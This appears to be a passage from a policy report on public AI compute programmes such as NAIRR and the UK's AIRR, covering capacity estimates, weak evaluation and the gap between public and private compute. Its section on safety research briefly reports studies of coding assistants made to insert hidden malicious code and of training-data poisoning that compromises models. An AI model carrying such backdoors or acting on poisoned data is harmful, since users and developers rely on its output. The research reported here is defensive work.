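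There is less evidence on use and results. In September 2026, Lavinda examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes and found that seven, including NAIRR, reported no measure of use or outcomes. NSF does describe individual projects, such as a model that identifies crop pests and another that helps plan treatment for cervical cancer. It says many teams could not otherwise have done their work, or would have struggled to. That may well be true, but examples chosen by the funder can't show how many teams would have found computing power elsewhere.

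The number of private partners has not grown in step with the programme. OpenMined counted 26 outside partners after one year, and NSF counted 28 private contributors after two years and "over 25" in September 2026. The number of projects more than tripled in that time. Existing partners may have increased their donations. A programme that relies on them should publish the computing hours each one supplies and the date its commitment ends.

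Demand is another weak measure of success. According to OpenMined, applicants requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the pilot's first year, enough to run about 11,400 GPUs continuously for a year. OpenMined takes this as proof of a massive unmet need. Some of the demand surely reflects real need, but applicants often inflate their requests for free compute, as in Canada.

### How much compute the pilot started with

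In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's early capacity. It listed the hardware at the six federally supported sites as of April that year, converted each system's speed to 16-bit operations and added them up. The total was 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, which CSET equated to roughly 5,000 H100s. The speed per chip implied by that conversion is consistent with a slower version of the H100. At the 989 trillion operations a second used in the earlier estimates, the same capacity would equal about 3,800 H100s.

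Researchers could use much less than this. One supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of the capacity, and its operators planned to retire it in October 2024. Most of the machines also served other kinds of research. CSET therefore made a second estimate by multiplying the hours awarded to AI projects by the speed of each machine. This came to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, assuming perfect efficiency and leaving out 750,000 hours not yet assigned to a system.

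One H100 at peak speed would take about 900,000 hours to provide the compute that CSET counted for the whole early American pilot. The UK's 2026 open call offered up to 1.4 million GPU-hours to a single project, so one British team could have received more than that.

Industry was far ahead even then, and has since grown much faster. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2025 it projected that Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026.

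| System | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, six sites together | April 2024 | About 5,000 |
| Largest single AI data centre | August 2024 | 80,000 |
| Largest single AI data centre | June 2025 | 300,000 |
| All compute used by OpenAI | December 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Colossus 2 | Projected for 2026 | 1.4 million |

In 2024, the largest data centre had 16 times the pilot's capacity, and Colossus 2 would have 280 times the pilot's capacity. The second ratio compares a new data centre with an old estimate of NAIRR, which has since lost Summit and gained newer chips. One addition was 272 Nvidia chips for Delta and DeltaAI, two machines at the University of Illinois. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* says these machines now provide NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million A100 GPU-hours a year. By peak speed, that is about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours. This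 is enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimates 27 times, but less than a fifth of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs.

### Official evaluations

NSF planned to evaluate the NAIRR pilot in the 2026 financial year, which ended in September, if resources allowed (NSF, 2025). Evaluators would examine either the pilot's lessons or its early results, and only in one of three fields: trustworthy AI, health, or environment and infrastructure. They might use interviews, documents and descriptive statistics. The plan mentions no comparison with unsuccessful applicants, so the evaluation could identify good projects but not show how many depended on NAIRR. There appears to be no published result as of early December 2026.

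The pilot's goals would make it hard to judge whether it had worked. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report, lists them as demonstrating the concept, spurring innovation, increasing the diversity of talent, improving capacity and advancing safe and trustworthy AI. None has a numerical target, so almost any outcome could count as progress.

In the UK, the main finding Salmon reports from London Economics' evaluation of AIRR is about strained capacity rather than what users achieved. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that the machine had nearly 4,000 users in its first year and that every call for access was oversubscribed. These figures, like the demand from start-ups, show that researchers want the machine, but they don't show whether the research was worth the money.

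The European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's wider AI investments in 2024 for outdated and vague targets and for poor coordination and monitoring, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. That audit came too early to judge EuroHPC's AI Factories, and the court does not seem to have published an audit of them since. Canada publishes unusually detailed annual figures on requests and awards, which let outsiders check how severe the rationing is but don't measure what the awarded time produced.

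### The gap between universities and companies

Public programmes have given many researchers access to machines they could not have bought, but they have not narrowed the overall gap between public and private computing power. The private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for private ones. In early 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of the largest known private one, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

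Britain's plans would not reverse the decline of public computing power relative to private. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister says the government will invest up to £2 billion in public compute and expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold by 2030. Measured from the announcement in January 2025, that is growth of about 1.8-fold a year, the same rate at which public clusters have been growing while falling behind private ones. At the private rate, capacity would grow more than 140-fold in five years.

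Individual researchers work on a much smaller scale. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences and surveyed 229 authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, though papers often understate the total. Of the authors whose figures the researchers could compare, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could also use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

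#### How much the gap matters

A researcher with few chips can still do influential work. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, analysed 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90% of the reported GPU capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

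These results cover published papers that disclosed their hardware, and only 39% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. They also leave out projects that researchers never attempted because they had too few chips. A university team that can't train a large model will choose another question. Its paper may do well, but nobody independent of the companies will have answered the original question.

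Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, find a stronger link across 27 scientific fields. They estimate that papers combining AI with supercomputing have a 16% chance of introducing a new term that later researchers adopt, compared with about 5% for papers that use neither. They acknowledge that the link may exist because stronger scientists are quicker to use supercomputers. The two studies are compatible if access to any large machine matters more than access to the largest one. That would favour many medium-sized awards, though neither study tested the idea.

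#### Between countries

As of April 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%, according to figures that Bianchini and colleagues cite. Countries with more computing power also produced more breakthrough papers, which may partly reflect their larger research budgets.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that widening access would help considerably but was unlikely to do much to close the divide in AI research, partly because skilled people, like computing power, are concentrated. A programme open only to a country's own institutions cannot help researchers elsewhere. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend a strategy for access to public-interest compute and want funders to tie renewal to regular reports on outcomes. Such reports would be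 just as useful for NAIRR and AIRR.

### Compute for safety research

Governments provide some compute for AI safety through their general programmes. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR and found that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. NAIRR also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project that lets researchers examine the internal workings of large language models.

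Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, using Isambard-AI, to study data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts a model's training data. A few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Another AI Security Institute project examined how depictions of AI in training data affect a model's later behaviour.

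No one appears to have published a total of the GPU-hours that either country has granted for safety work. Any total would also depend on how safety work is defined, since a study of insecure code could count as safety, cybersecurity or software engineering.

Whether compute was the main constraint depends on the research. A poisoning experiment requires training models on corrupted data, probably many times, so a team with four GPUs could do only a small version. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a 70-billion-parameter model for study, but training it takes several times as many. Researchers who want to look inside a company's unreleased model need the company's permission, which access to a public supercomputer doesn't give them.

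Money for staff can be as scarce as compute. NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and its success rate for applicants fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that the grants NSF has terminated since April 2025 included work on detecting deepfakes. A researcher who loses such a grant may have no staff left to use the GPU-hours. The evidence supports reserving large awards for safety experiments that involve training, but it doesn't show that compute was the main obstacle for the field as a whole.

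### Too small to matter, or a subsidy for chipmakers?

Public compute is too small, as critics say, if the aim is to match the leading companies. Officials could narrow the gap by giving it to fewer projects. The American Institute of Physics reported that when the pilot began, Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory supported choosing a few large projects through a consortium, an approach that had worked for urgent research during the COVID-19 pandemic. But even all of the pilot's early capacity would be well under 1% of what Colossus 2 was due to have. Concentrating it would let a few teams run more ambitious experiments, but officials would have to turn away hundreds of smaller teams.

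The size matters much less for work that companies neglect. On Isambard-AI, a team led by University College London has built AI support for Welsh, Scots Gaelic and Cornish, which have too few speakers to attract much investment. Another project uses cameras to spot early signs of illness in dairy cattle. The argument is weaker for Prima Mente's research on Alzheimer's disease, because it is a start-up in a field where investors already spend heavily. Reviewers could test whether companies would neglect a project by asking the applicant who else would pay for it, and checking later whether anyone did.

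The complaint about subsidising chipmakers is partly justified. The University of Bristol values Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia chips at around £25,000 each, or £136 million, nearly two-fifths of the planned investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn. But any buyer of AI chips has to pay someone for them, and these chips make up less than 0.1% of the world's stock, based on the total The Decoder reported. Losing the order would barely affect Nvidia, particularly during a shortage.

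Donated credits may benefit a supplier more than direct sales. Students who learn on one company's tools are likely to ask for them in their next job, and a laboratory that writes its software for one type of chip will find switching expensive. Public programmes can reduce this dependence by offering more than one kind of chip, as AIRR does with its AMD machine, and by paying for the staff time needed to move software between them.
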